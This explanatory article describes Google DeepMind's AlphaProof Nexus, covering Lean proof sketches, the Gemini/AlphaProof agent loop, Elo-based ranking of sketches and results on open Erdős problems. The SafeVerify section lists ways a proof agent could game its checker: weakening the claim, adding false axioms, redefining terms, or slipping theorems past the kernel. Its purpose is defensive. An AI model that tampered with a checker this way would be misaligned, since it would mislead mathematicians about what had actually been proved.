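# AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's system for proving open mathematical problems, and its publication in Science

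## The Science paper and the background it needs

AlphaProof Nexus is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Google's Gemini language models write the proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A program checks that code step by step. DeepMind has used the system mainly on open problems, questions that nobody is known to have answered.

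The team first described AlphaProof Nexus on 21 May 2026 in a preprint, a paper that authors post before journal reviewers have judged it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that the system had settled 9 of 353 open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The paper has twenty authors, from Google DeepMind, Google and Aarhus University in Denmark. The Aarhus author, Gergely Bérczi, was the first research mathematician to work with the system. He chose suitable problems, checked solutions and helped write up the proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

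*Science* published the paper, with a commentary, on 8 October 2026, twenty weeks after the preprint and a few weeks after a dispute broke out over an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The paper had passed peer review, as the Science Media Center Germany noted in its introduction to Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), *KI in der Mathematik*, a set of comments from three mathematicians. The main results were unchanged. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), covering the *Science* version for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reported the same 9 of 353 and 44 of 492, and the same finding that a much simpler version of the system could solve the same nine Erdős problems.

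DeepMind has put all the Lean proofs in a public repository, with prose versions of some of the main ones. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the system is not public. Outsiders can therefore check any of the proofs on a home computer without trusting DeepMind, but they cannot rerun the search that found them.

### Why informal proofs from a machine are costly to trust

Proofs in mathematics journals are written in prose. The author skips steps that a specialist can fill in, and referees decide whether the argument holds. Mathematicians call such a proof informal, however rigorous it is. Language models can now write informal proofs of research-level statements, but they also write wrong ones that look much the same. A false step may be plausible, so someone who knows the field has to read every line to find it.

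First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished problems, gives some idea of how much work it takes to check AI-generated proofs. In its first round, early in 2026, language models solved between six and eight of ten problems, but the good solutions were mixed with "an enormous amount of garbage", as the mathematician Daniel Litt says in Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*. For the second round, the organisers brought in about thirty expert referees to grade four AI systems on ten new problems, Aarhus University reports, and the best system solved six. DeepMind's Erdős run covered 353 problems and failed on nearly all of them. At the same ratio of about three referees per problem, it would have needed about a thousand people, most of them reading failed arguments.

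A formal proof avoids most of this reading. It spells out every step in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check it.

### How a Lean proof works

Here is a small theorem in Lean, without its proof:

```
theorem a_lt_c (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < c) : a < c := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces three natural numbers and two assumptions, `h₁` (a is less than b) and `h₂` (b is less than c). The claim, that a is less than c, follows the last single colon. The proof goes after `by`, where for now there is only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for an unproved step.

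Lean will compile this file, with a warning. The warning matters because `sorry` closes any goal, even a false one. The online tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes uses it to "prove" `False`, which has no proof. A `sorry` can also be hidden in a lemma that the theorem depends on only indirectly. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes a command that prints every axiom behind a theorem. The list includes `sorryAx` if the theorem depends on a `sorry` anywhere.

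To replace the placeholder, the author writes tactics, which are instructions for building the proof. Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* likens them to the directions in an ordinary proof, where the writer tells the reader to unfold a definition or apply the previous lemma. Lean keeps track of the pending goal, the statement that still needs a proof, and displays it after the sign ⊢. In the example the goal starts out as `⊢ a < c`, and two tactics are enough:

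```
theorem a_lt_c (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a < b) (h₂ : b < c) : a < c := by
  apply lt_trans h₁
  exact h₂
```

The name `lt_trans` refers to the known fact that if x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z. Here `h₁` supplies the first condition, so the goal changes from `a < c` to `b < c`. In general, using `apply` with a proof that P implies Q changes the goal from Q to P, as the tables in *Tactics*, a chapter of an online Lean course, show. The second tactic completes the proof, since `h₂` is exactly the statement `b < c`. Other tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which must be proved to complete the proof.

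If the author had stopped after the first tactic and put `sorry` in place of the second, the file would still compile, with `b < c` left unproved. A file in that state is a proof sketch, and each unproved statement in it is a subgoal. Sketches are useful in long proofs because the author can settle the outline first and prove the subgoals later, in any order. AlphaProof Nexus works on sketches of this kind.

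A tactic may be a complicated program with bugs, but Lean does not rely on the tactic being correct. Each tactic contributes to a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and a separate core program, the kernel, checks that term. According to Lean's language reference, checkers written by other programmers can verify the same term independently. A buggy tactic can waste the user's time, but Lean would accept a false theorem only if the kernel also failed to catch the error.

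The fact `lt_trans` comes from Mathlib, the large shared library of mathematics in Lean. Without it, every proof would have to start from the axioms. According to Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib contributor, the library has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors (*Introduction to Mathlib*). It still covers only a small part of mathematics. According to a feature article in Nature, the big catch of the approach is the limited range of what people can write in Lean or translate into it. If Mathlib doesn't define an object, somebody has to write a definition before anyone can state a question about it in Lean.

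### Where the open problems come from

Erdős left behind a huge number of questions, many of them short to state and very hard to answer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 of them. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 652 were still open in August 2026.

Bloom's list is in English. The translations into Lean code come from Formal Conjectures, an open repository that DeepMind hosts and volunteers contribute to. An open problem there is a precise statement with `sorry` where the proof should be, much like the first version of the small theorem above. Solving the problem means replacing `sorry` with a proof. Many Erdős problems take the form "Is it true that...?", and for these a system may prove either the statement or its negation.

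The repository has kept growing since the preprint came out. By November 2026 it held 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open conjectures, according to *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026). The Erdős problems supply 827 of the open ones. That is more than the number of open problems on Bloom's site, because one problem often yields several statements, such as its separate parts, special cases and stronger versions. Most of the statements are in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things). Firsching and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance, which suits a system that depends on Mathlib. *Formal Conjectures* and the AlphaProof Nexus paper share five authors, so some of the same people built both the test and the system, though anyone can inspect the statements.

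Inspection is necessary because the kernel checks a proof against the statement as written, not against what Erdős meant. A Lean statement that misses the meaning of the original question is called a misformalization. For example, one contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but the code required an odd coefficient at every power of the variable. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is zero, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. The fix was to check coefficients only up to the degree.

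Firsching and colleagues sorted 291 such errors by cause. In nearly half, the translator had misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or misplacing a "for all". Another 35 percent came from quirks in how Lean represents things, like the polynomial example. Only one was a mathematical mistake in the source. They also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements, drawn mostly from solved problems and supporting material, and found 14 that did not match their originals. Seven of these were still reasonable problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than they should have been. The last group is the dangerous one, because a system can solve such a statement without answering the original question. A person therefore reviews any proof of an open conjecture before the problem is marked as solved in the repository.

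The label "open" can also be wrong. The maintainers froze 100 open statements as a benchmark and have since moved 17 of them to the solved category, three because someone found an existing answer in the literature.

The other source of problems is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), founded by the mathematician Neil Sloane. Each entry gives the first terms of a sequence of whole numbers, such as the primes, along with formulas, references and remarks. Some remarks are conjectures, in which a contributor has noticed a pattern in computer-generated terms but has no proof that it continues. Unlike most Erdős problems, these conjectures may have no history of people trying to solve them.

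### Checking a proof in Lean and finding one there

News stories about AI and mathematics often mention Lean without explaining which of its two main uses they mean. In one, a person or a model finds an informal proof, and somebody then translates it into Lean to check it. The Nature feature describes how Bin Dong of Peking University and his collaborators verified the solution of an algebra problem this way, and how the start-up Math, Inc. used a translating program to speed up the formalization of work for which Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result also came with Lean code, which Firsching and colleagues cite.

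AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean earlier, during the search. The model writes in Lean from the start, the compiler returns error messages after every edit, and the model uses them to make the next edit. Wrong steps show up during the session, while the model can still fix them.

Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that experts need to vet an informal AI proof carefully even when the plan is to formalize it later. In their own system, Lean rejects the failed proofs, so mathematicians see only those that have passed. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the intended problem and whether the proof is new or interesting, which Lean cannot do.

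However, a model that has to write in Lean is limited to mathematics that Lean can express, and it has far less human-written material to learn from than a model that writes prose. Informal systems have neither limitation, and DeepMind is developing those too, including its AI Co-Mathematician, which Bérczi also tested.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's earlier system AlphaProof, which found proofs directly in Lean, became known in July 2024, when DeepMind ran it on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof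 solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

The pupils had two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of the system's solutions took up to three days. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand beforehand.

AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. DeepMind first trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each one and trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which let it move on to harder problems. Its learning algorithm was AlphaZero, which had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof continued training on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself.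 DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof Nexus can use AlphaProof as a tool to try to prove single subgoals within a larger proof.

The second ancestor, AlphaEvolve, dates from 2025 and does not use Lean. It writes computer programs by a process modelled loosely on evolution. A language model proposes changes to an existing program, and an evaluator runs the new version and scores it, perhaps for speed. The versions with the best scores become the starting points for further changes, so the scores rise over many rounds.

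This scheme works poorly for proofs. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that Lean checks only whether a sketch compiles and whether the proof is complete. Two sketches that both compile and both have gaps get the same result, even if one is a single lemma away from a proof and the other is hopeless. To evolve proofs as AlphaEvolve evolves programs, DeepMind needed another way to compare incomplete sketches.

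## How AlphaProof Nexus searches for a proof

AlphaProof Nexus is a framework for building agents that search for proofs. DeepMind built four of them, labelled (A) to (D). Each starts from a Lean file with `sorry` where the proof should be and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proof. The agents differ in whether they can use AlphaProof to prove small subgoals and whether they use an evolutionary search, in which many subagents put their unfinished proof sketches into a shared pool and mostly continue from the ones that look most promising.

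| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Evolutionary search over a shared pool |
|---|---|---|
| (A), the basic agent | no | no |
| (B) | yes | no |
| (C) | no | yes |
| (D), the full-featured agent | yes | yes |

DeepMind used the full-featured agent for its large runs on open problems and compared it with the other three afterwards.

### The input file

Before a run, the user marks the parts of the Lean file that the agent may change. The markers are ordinary comments, so Lean ignores them when it compiles the file. In outline, a marked file looks like this:

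```
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- new definitions and lemmas can go here
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem target :
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
    True
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ↔ Conjecture := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

`Conjecture` stands for the full formal statement of the problem, and ↔ means "if and only if". The agent may write proof steps, helper lemmas and definitions between EVOLVE-BLOCK markers, and it may change the value of an expression between EVOLVE-VALUE markers. It must leave the rest of the file, including the conjecture, unchanged.

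In this example, the marked value is the answer to the open question. "True if and only if the conjecture holds" is equivalent to the conjecture, and "False if and only if the conjecture holds" is equivalent to its negation. An agent can therefore switch from trying to prove the conjecture to trying to disprove it by changing one word. Adamczewski (2026) explains the device this way in *OEIS OPEN*, a benchmark paper from the research group Epoch AI. The agent still has to prove the equivalence, whichever value it picks.

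A reviewer has to check the value as well as the proof. If an agent replaced `True` with the conjecture itself, the theorem would read "the conjecture holds if and only if the conjecture holds". Lean would accept a one-line proof of that, but the conjecture would remain unsolved.

The marked value can also be a number or a formula. For an optimization problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues marked the schedule that sets an algorithm's parameters, and the agent searched for a good schedule and a proof about it at the same time. Users can supply notes in ordinary language or background knowledge written in Lean, but the agents can run without either.

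### The basic agent: edit, compile, try again

The basic agent is a set of subagents that start from the same file and don't communicate with each other. Each subagent works in episodes, during which Gemini reasons about the problem in text and then calls a search-and-replace tool, specifying a passage in the file and its replacement. AlphaProof Nexus makes the change, compiles the file and sends Lean's output back to Gemini to guide the next edit.

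The small theorem from the previous section illustrates this feedback. Suppose the file already contains `apply lt_trans h₁`, which leaves the goal `b < c`, and the model tries to finish with `exact h₁`. Lean rejects the line with an error message showing that `h₁` proves `a < b` but the goal is `b < c`, which is enough information to replace `h₁` with `h₂`. In a long proof, the error might instead be a lemma name that does not exist in Mathlib, or a condition that the model did not prove before using a lemma.

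Compiler errors help much less with strategy. Lean can reject a bad step, but a sketch can compile without errors even when its whole approach is hopeless. The basic agent relies only on the language model's judgement to decide when to change approach.

At the end of an episode, AlphaProof Nexus checks the file. If it contains a complete proof, all the subagents stop. If the file is sound but still contains `sorry`, the subagent adds a comment summarizing its findings, and the next episode starts from that file. If the file fails the check, for example because it does not compile, the subagent goes back to the sketch it had before the episode.

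The next episode is a new conversation. Gemini receives the file but nothing else from earlier episodes, so if it dropped an idea without leaving a comment in the file, it may try that idea again. However, it doesn't have to work through a long record of old edits and error messages. Programmers call this pattern a Ralph loop, in which a program repeatedly runs a coding model on the same files, each time in a new conversation, until the job is finished.

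The prompt for the basic agent fits on a page. It warns the model that only the contents of the file will reach the next session, and tells it to work as if there were no next session. It suggests that a stuck model study special cases, or state a more general version of the problem as a lemma and try to prove that. It also mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The Lean file is the only part of the prompt that is specific to the problem.

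Gemini's output is partly random, so subagents that start from the same file soon try different proofs. That gives the basic agent several chances at a problem. But if one subagent proves a useful lemma, the others don't have access to it.

Other teams have since built on this design. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover from Meta that keeps the simple loop but adds tools for searching Mathlib and has a model summarize each failed session for the next one.

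### Sending subgoals to AlphaProof

Agent (B) runs the same loop with one more tool, AlphaProof. Its subagents can write a sketch with several gaps and use AlphaProof to fill them. To prove a subgoal, AlphaProof searches a tree with that subgoal at the root. Each branch is a tactic it could apply, and each tactic leads to a new set of pending goals.

In an AlphaZero-style search, a simulation is one pass down the tree to a position that the search has not yet explored. AlphaProof Nexus typically allows 400 simulations for a subgoal and also sets a time limit. Running AlphaProof this way takes relatively little computation. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. AlphaProof Nexus omits this training because it takes far more computation, which DeepMind preferred to use for Gemini.

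AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The system inserts a proof directly into the sketch in place of the `sorry`, but adds a disproof or failure message to Gemini's prompt.

Disproofs are useful because a file with `sorry` in place of a proof compiles even if the statement is false. Suppose a proof needs n² ≥ 2n for large n, and the model states it as a lemma for every natural number. The lemma is false at n = 1, but the file still compiles, and the model could waste many edits trying to prove it. If AlphaProof returns a disproof, the model can add the condition n ≥ 2 and carry on. A failure message is harder to interpret, because the subgoal may be false, or it may be true but too difficult for a search of 400 simulations.

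In the full-featured agent, each episode can include at most 5 AlphaProof queries and 90 search-and-replace edits. One query can cover all the open subgoals in a sketch, so the query limit is less restrictive than it sounds. The prompt tells the model to use AlphaProof often and to break even seemingly simple steps into manageable subgoals. It also forbids covering several steps of reasoning with a single `sorry`, but Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent often did something similar, moving the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma.

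Earlier provers divided the work similarly. Draft-Sketch-Prove, from 2022, had a language model write an informal outline and then translate it into formal steps. In AlphaProof Nexus, the outline is already in Lean, so the compiler can confirm that the theorem follows from the subgoals before they are proved.

### The shared cache of subgoals

When ten subagents work on versions of the same sketch, they are likely to produce some of the same subgoals. To avoid repeating searches, the full-featured agent stores AlphaProof's results in a cache that covers the entire pool.

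The system computes a hash, a short code that identifies the subgoal, from each subgoal's exact Lean statement and the hypotheses available at that point, and looks it up in the cache. If AlphaProof has already proved the subgoal in any earlier sketch, the system copies the stored proof into the new sketch. It also reuses disproofs. It sends only new subgoals to AlphaProof, in batches that run at the same time.

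The match has to be exact. If two subagents state the same fact but one has an extra hypothesis in scope, the hashes differ and AlphaProof has to start again. The prompt includes an instruction to remove irrelevant hypotheses before writing `sorry`. Removing them presumably makes the subgoals easier for AlphaProof and should also produce more cache matches.

The cache lets subagents benefit from each other's work. A sketch with a bad overall plan may still contain a subgoal that another sketch needs. If AlphaProof has already proved that subgoal, the other subagent gets the proof without seeing the sketch it came from.

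The system also uses the cache after an episode ends. It collects the remaining gaps in the sketch, fills those with cached proofs and sends the others to AlphaProof. A sketch can therefore become a complete proof after Gemini has finished editing it.

### Why the evolutionary search needs ratings

In agents (C) and (D), a subagent adds its new sketch to a shared database when it finishes an episode. Its next episode starts from a sketch chosen from that database, which may well be a different subagent's rather than its own latest.

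For this to work better than picking sketches at random, the system needs a way to identify which ones are worth continuing. AlphaEvolve can use the scores of its programs, but Lean gives the same result for every incomplete sketch.

The number of gaps in a sketch is a misleading measure of progress. A sketch with eight `sorry`s may be almost finished if they are all routine calculations, while one with a single `sorry` may be no closer to a proof if the unproved lemma just restates the original theorem.

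DeepMind's solution was to have a second language model judge the sketches. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is cheaper than the model that writes the proofs, reads seven sketches at a time and ranks them. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose seven as a compromise, since a larger group gives more information per call but makes the model read more text at once.

The raters' prompt lists its criteria in order of importance. The first is strategy. An approach that could extend to the full theorem should rank above one that relies on brute-force computation. The second is the kind of gaps the sketch leaves. A sketch may omit standard technical steps but not the main idea of the proof, a gap the prompt calls a "miracle". The third is logical correctness. The rater also receives AlphaProof's results on the subgoals, with a warning that a failure by AlphaProof doesn't mean the sketch is bad.

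A language model produces these rankings, and they can be wrong. When the team examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems, several relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. Such mistakes waste computation because subagents keep working on sketches that cannot succeed. But they cannot lead the system to accept a false proof, since the ratings are not used in the final check.

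### Turning rankings into Elo scores

Each ranking covers only seven sketches, and rankings from different matches may contradict each other. To combine them, AlphaProof Nexus uses the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings. It gives every sketch a positive number λ, its strength, and treats a ranking as a series of draws. A sketch's chance of taking first place is its own strength divided by the total strength of all the sketches in the match. The same rule then decides second place among those that remain, and so on down the list. The probability that seven sketches finish in the order 1, 2, …, 7 is therefore

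```
   λ₁              λ₂                    λ₆
───────────  ×  ───────────  ×  …  ×  ─────────
λ₁ + … + λ₇     λ₂ + … + λ₇            λ₆ + λ₇
```

In a smaller example, three sketches have strengths 6, 3 and 1. The strongest comes first with probability 6/10. If it does, the next strongest comes second with probability 3/4. The chance that all three are ranked in order of strength is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so under the model a different order is more likely than not, even with strengths this far apart.

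The system estimates the strengths by Bayesian inference, which starts from an assumption about how strengths are spread and updates it using the rankings. It initially assumes that each strength λ follows a gamma distribution with shape 1 and a random rate, which itself follows a gamma distribution with shape and rate 1. This assumption allows for a few sketches that are far stronger than the rest. It also makes a sketch that has not yet played a match equally likely to have a strength above or below 1.

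The updated distribution has no simple formula, so the system draws samples from it by a method known as Gibbs sampling. It discards the first 200 draws and keeps the next 1,000. The average of a sketch's 1,000 values becomes its estimated strength, and the spread of the values indicates how uncertain the estimate is. The last step converts the strength to the scale that chess players use:

```
Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(strength)
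```

A strength of 1 gives a score of 1200, and the sketches with strengths 3 and 6 would score about 1391 and 1511. Multiplying the strength by ten adds 400 points. When one sketch leads another by 400 points, the rater should prefer it about ten times out of eleven.

The system chooses which sketches to compare in a match by a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each sketch from the range of strengths that fit that sketch's results so far, and picks the sketch with the highest value. This tends to select strong sketches and those whose strength is uncertain enough that they might turn out to be strong. The system repeats the draw until it has made seven picks. If the same sketch comes up more than once, the spare places go to the sketches with the most uncertain strengths. Sketches that have clearly done badly are rarely picked again, so the raters spend most of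 their effort ranking the strongest sketches.

### Choosing the next parent

AlphaProof Nexus uses the ratings to choose which sketch to continue from, following a rule called P-UCB. DeepMind's game-playing programs have used this type of formula to choose which moves to explore. If the system always continued from the top-rated sketch, a single mistake by the raters could send all ten subagents down the same dead end.

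The system first removes all but the 64 sketches with the highest Elo scores, and rescales those scores so that they run from 0 to 1. The rescaled score is q. The parent for the next episode is the sketch with the highest value of

```
score = q + c × √(ΣV) / (v + 1)
```

Here v is the number of times the system has picked this sketch, ΣV is the total number of picks for all 64 sketches, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 0.2. The second term is a bonus for sketches the system has rarely picked. It shrinks each time the system picks the sketch and grows slowly as the system picks others.

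Suppose the 64 sketches have been picked 400 times in total. The square root of 400 is 20, so each sketch's bonus is 0.2 × 20 / (v + 1), or 4 / (v + 1).

| | q | v | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much-visited sketch | 0.9 | 39 | 4 / 40 = 0.1 | 1.0 |
| New sketch | 0.5 | 0 | 4 / 1 = 4.0 | 4.5 |

The new sketch wins easily, although its rating is much lower. Its bonus falls to about 2 after one pick and to about 1 after three. If these were the only two candidates and their ratings did not change, the system would pick the new sketch eight times in a row before going back to the old one.

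Once the total number of picks passes 100, the bonus lifts an unvisited sketch at the very bottom of the top 64 above any sketch that has already been picked, even the one with the best rating. At exactly 100 picks they tie, because the unvisited sketch scores 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and a top-rated sketch with a single pick scores 1 + 2/2 = 2. After that point, every sketch in the top 64 gets at least one episode before the system returns to one it has already picked. A sketch outside the top 64 gets none unless its rating improves or the ratings of others fall. The Elo scores first determine which sketches enter the top 64. They have more influence on the choice between sketches that have been picked many times, because the bonuses are small by then.

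Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the constant 0.2 and the limit of 64 based on the system's performance rather than theory.

### A full round of the search

An episode starts from the sketch that P-UCB chooses. The system puts this sketch into the prompt, along with two others from the database as inspiration and AlphaProof's earlier results on the subgoals. It sometimes adds an instruction at random, such as to decompose the unsolved goals, combine ideas from earlier attempts or try something completely new. Without these instructions, a language model given the same good sketch many times might keep proposing much the same changes. AlphaEvolve uses the same technique.

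Gemini then edits the file, reads Lean's responses and calls AlphaProof, as in agent (B). When the episode ends, the system checks that the target theorem is unchanged, tries to fill the remaining gaps from the cache or with AlphaProof, and adds the sketch to the database. The parent sketch also stays in the database, so the full-featured agent can start the next episode from the parent again or from another sketch. In the basic agent, a subagent that makes its file worse during an episode has to continue from that file if it compiles and passes the check.

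Ten prover subagents normally run in parallel with the raters, without waiting for one another. A new sketch enters the database as soon as it passes its checks, and the raters then compare it with other sketches to give it an Elo score.

### SafeVerify and the ways a proof can cheat

A system that keeps editing until a checker accepts the result may satisfy the checker without solving the problem. In the small theorem, for instance, an agent could change the claim from `a < c` to `a < c + 1`, which is easier to prove. It could also keep the claim and add an axiom stating that every number is less than every other number. In a problem about prime numbers, it could change the definition of "prime". Lean would compile all of these without an error because each is valid Lean.

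The markers show which parts of the file the model may change, but a separate program has to enforce the rule. After each episode, AlphaProof Nexus checks that the original theorem is intact but still permits `sorry`. A complete proof must then pass SafeVerify, an open-source checker that compares the finished file with the original problem.

According to Adamczewski, who used the same checker for Epoch AI's benchmark, the submission must contain a theorem with the same name and exactly the same statement as the target. Every definition that came with the problem must also be unchanged, unless the original left it as `sorry` for the solver to fill in. These requirements rule out the weaker claim and the altered definition of "prime".

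SafeVerify also allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second governs quotients, which treat different objects as the same, as a 12-hour clock does with 1 and 13. The third is the axiom of choice. SafeVerify rejects any proof that uses another axiom or a hidden `sorry`. This rule also excludes `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code. The tactic is fast, but a proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel being correct, and people have found ways to exploit that reliance on the compiler.

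Finally, SafeVerify runs every declaration in the submission through a fresh copy of the kernel. This second check is needed because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and such a program can add a supposed theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The fresh kernel would reject it. Because these programs could also be malicious, DeepMind compiles the generated files inside isolated containers, where they cannot reach the rest of the system.

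Some independent evidence about how well SafeVerify works comes from Adamczewski, who took the submissions of one language model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 492 conjectures and rechecked them with Comparator, a separate tool built for the same purpose. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 of the conjectures, and Comparator accepted 142 of these. The other five all involved conjectures with an unusual defect in their Lean statements. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. None of the disagreements was over an invalid argument for a sound statement. These were not DeepMind's own proofs, but they went through the same checker.

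### A logged run on Erdős problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues published part of the log from a successful run on Erdős problem 125, which shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. The problem concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The question is roughly whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to a given point, however high that point is. The agent proved that they do not.

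The Lean file had the usual markers around the parts that the agent could edit. The prompt included the current sketch and earlier attempts with their Elo ratings, so this episode built on previous work. Gemini first reasoned about the problem informally, then called AlphaProof on the open subgoals. AlphaProof proved all but one.

Gemini broke the remaining subgoal, which AlphaProof's search had been unable to prove, into three simpler lemmas. AlphaProof no longer had to discover these intermediate facts itself and could look for a short proof of each one.

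Gemini then called AlphaProof a second time, and AlphaProof proved everything that was left. The file no longer contained a `sorry`, and the agent finished by summarizing the attempt in ordinary language.

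## The test on 353 open Erdős problems

The run on problem 125 was one of 353. In early February 2026, DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on every open Erdős statement then in Formal Conjectures. The agent worked on each statement until it had a proof or had used up 3,000 episodes. Whenever it produced a proof, experts on the team checked whether the Lean statement matched the question Erdős had asked.

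The agent solved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent.

Each of the 344 failures followed a long search. An episode can include up to 90 edits and 5 AlphaProof queries, so 3,000 episodes allow up to 270,000 edits and 15,000 queries on a single statement.

Reporting the failures also makes the result more useful as evidence, because nobody can work out a success rate from nine solved problems without knowing how many were tried. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which the mathematician Terence Tao criticised how people report AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." DeepMind let the contents of the repository determine which problems it tried, and reported the outcome for all of them.

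### What the list favours

The list was not a random sample of Erdős's problems. Volunteers had translated only some of the 1,200 or so problems on Bloom's website, and they could translate only what Lean can express. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which probably helped the agent. Questions about whole numbers or finite graphs are easy to state because Mathlib already defines the terms, and it usually has many lemmas about the terms it defines.

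The volunteers did not select the problems for importance either. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for AI, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work anyone has put into them. Many that AI systems have solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. An agent that tries all 353 statements has a good chance of finding the few that nobody had seriously attempted. That is worth doing, but the 2.5 percent depends as much on which problems are listed as on the agent's ability.

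A later test shows how much the choice of problems matters. Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark used 68 open conjectures that Bloom had selected as the most interesting and apparently difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five language models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. That rate is close to AlphaProof Nexus's, but the problems were much harder on average and the model was newer.

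Firsching and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus, with modest budgets, on a random sample of 100 open statements from the whole of Formal Conjectures, not just the Erdős problems. None of the three systems solved any. A system with a true success rate of 2.5 percent would solve none of 100 statements about one time in twelve by chance. The budgets were also smaller than in the Erdős test, and the maintainers had already moved problems with known solutions out of the open category.

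### Nine statements under seven problem numbers

The system solved nine of the 353 Lean statements it was tested on. One numbered problem on Bloom's website can yield several Lean statements, and the nine solved statements belong to seven numbered problems. The usual summary, that the system solved nine Erdős problems, is therefore a little loose.

The last column of the table below gives the status of each numbered problem as a whole, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Upper and lower density are two ways to measure what share of the whole numbers a set makes up.

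| Statement | Year | Question | Agent's answer | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | Take an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Can it have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to N, for every large N? | Yes | Open |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Is there a c > 0 such that every set of this kind has fewer than N^(1−c) members up to N, for infinitely many N? | No | Open |
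| 26, variant | 1995 | Take a set whose reciprocals add up to infinity. For any share below 100 percent, can one add some k to every member so that the multiples of the new set make up at least that share of the whole numbers? | No | Resolved |
| 125 | 1996 | Add numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to numbers with only those digits in base 4. Do the sums have positive lower density? | No | Resolved |
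| 138, variant | 1981 | W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of 1 to N in two colours has k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Does W(k+1) − W(k) grow without limit? | Yes | Open |
| 152 | 1994 | In a Sidon set, different pairs of members always have different sums. As the set grows, does the number of sums with no other sum right next to them grow without limit? | Yes | Resolved |
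| 741(i) | 1994 | If the sums of pairs from a set have positive upper density, can one split the set into two parts whose own sums both have positive upper density? | Yes | Solved, depending on the reading |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | Is there a set such that every whole number is a member or a sum of two members, but however one splits the set in two, the sums from at least one part have arbitrarily long gaps? | Yes | Solved, depending on the reading |
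| 846 | 1992 | Suppose that any n points of an infinite set in the plane include at least a fixed share with no three on a line. Is the set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | No | Resolved |

The most repeated claim about the run concerns two questions that had been open for 56 years, which both the paper and Aarhus University highlight. They are parts (i) and (ii) of problem 12, which Erdős and András Sárközy posed in 1970.

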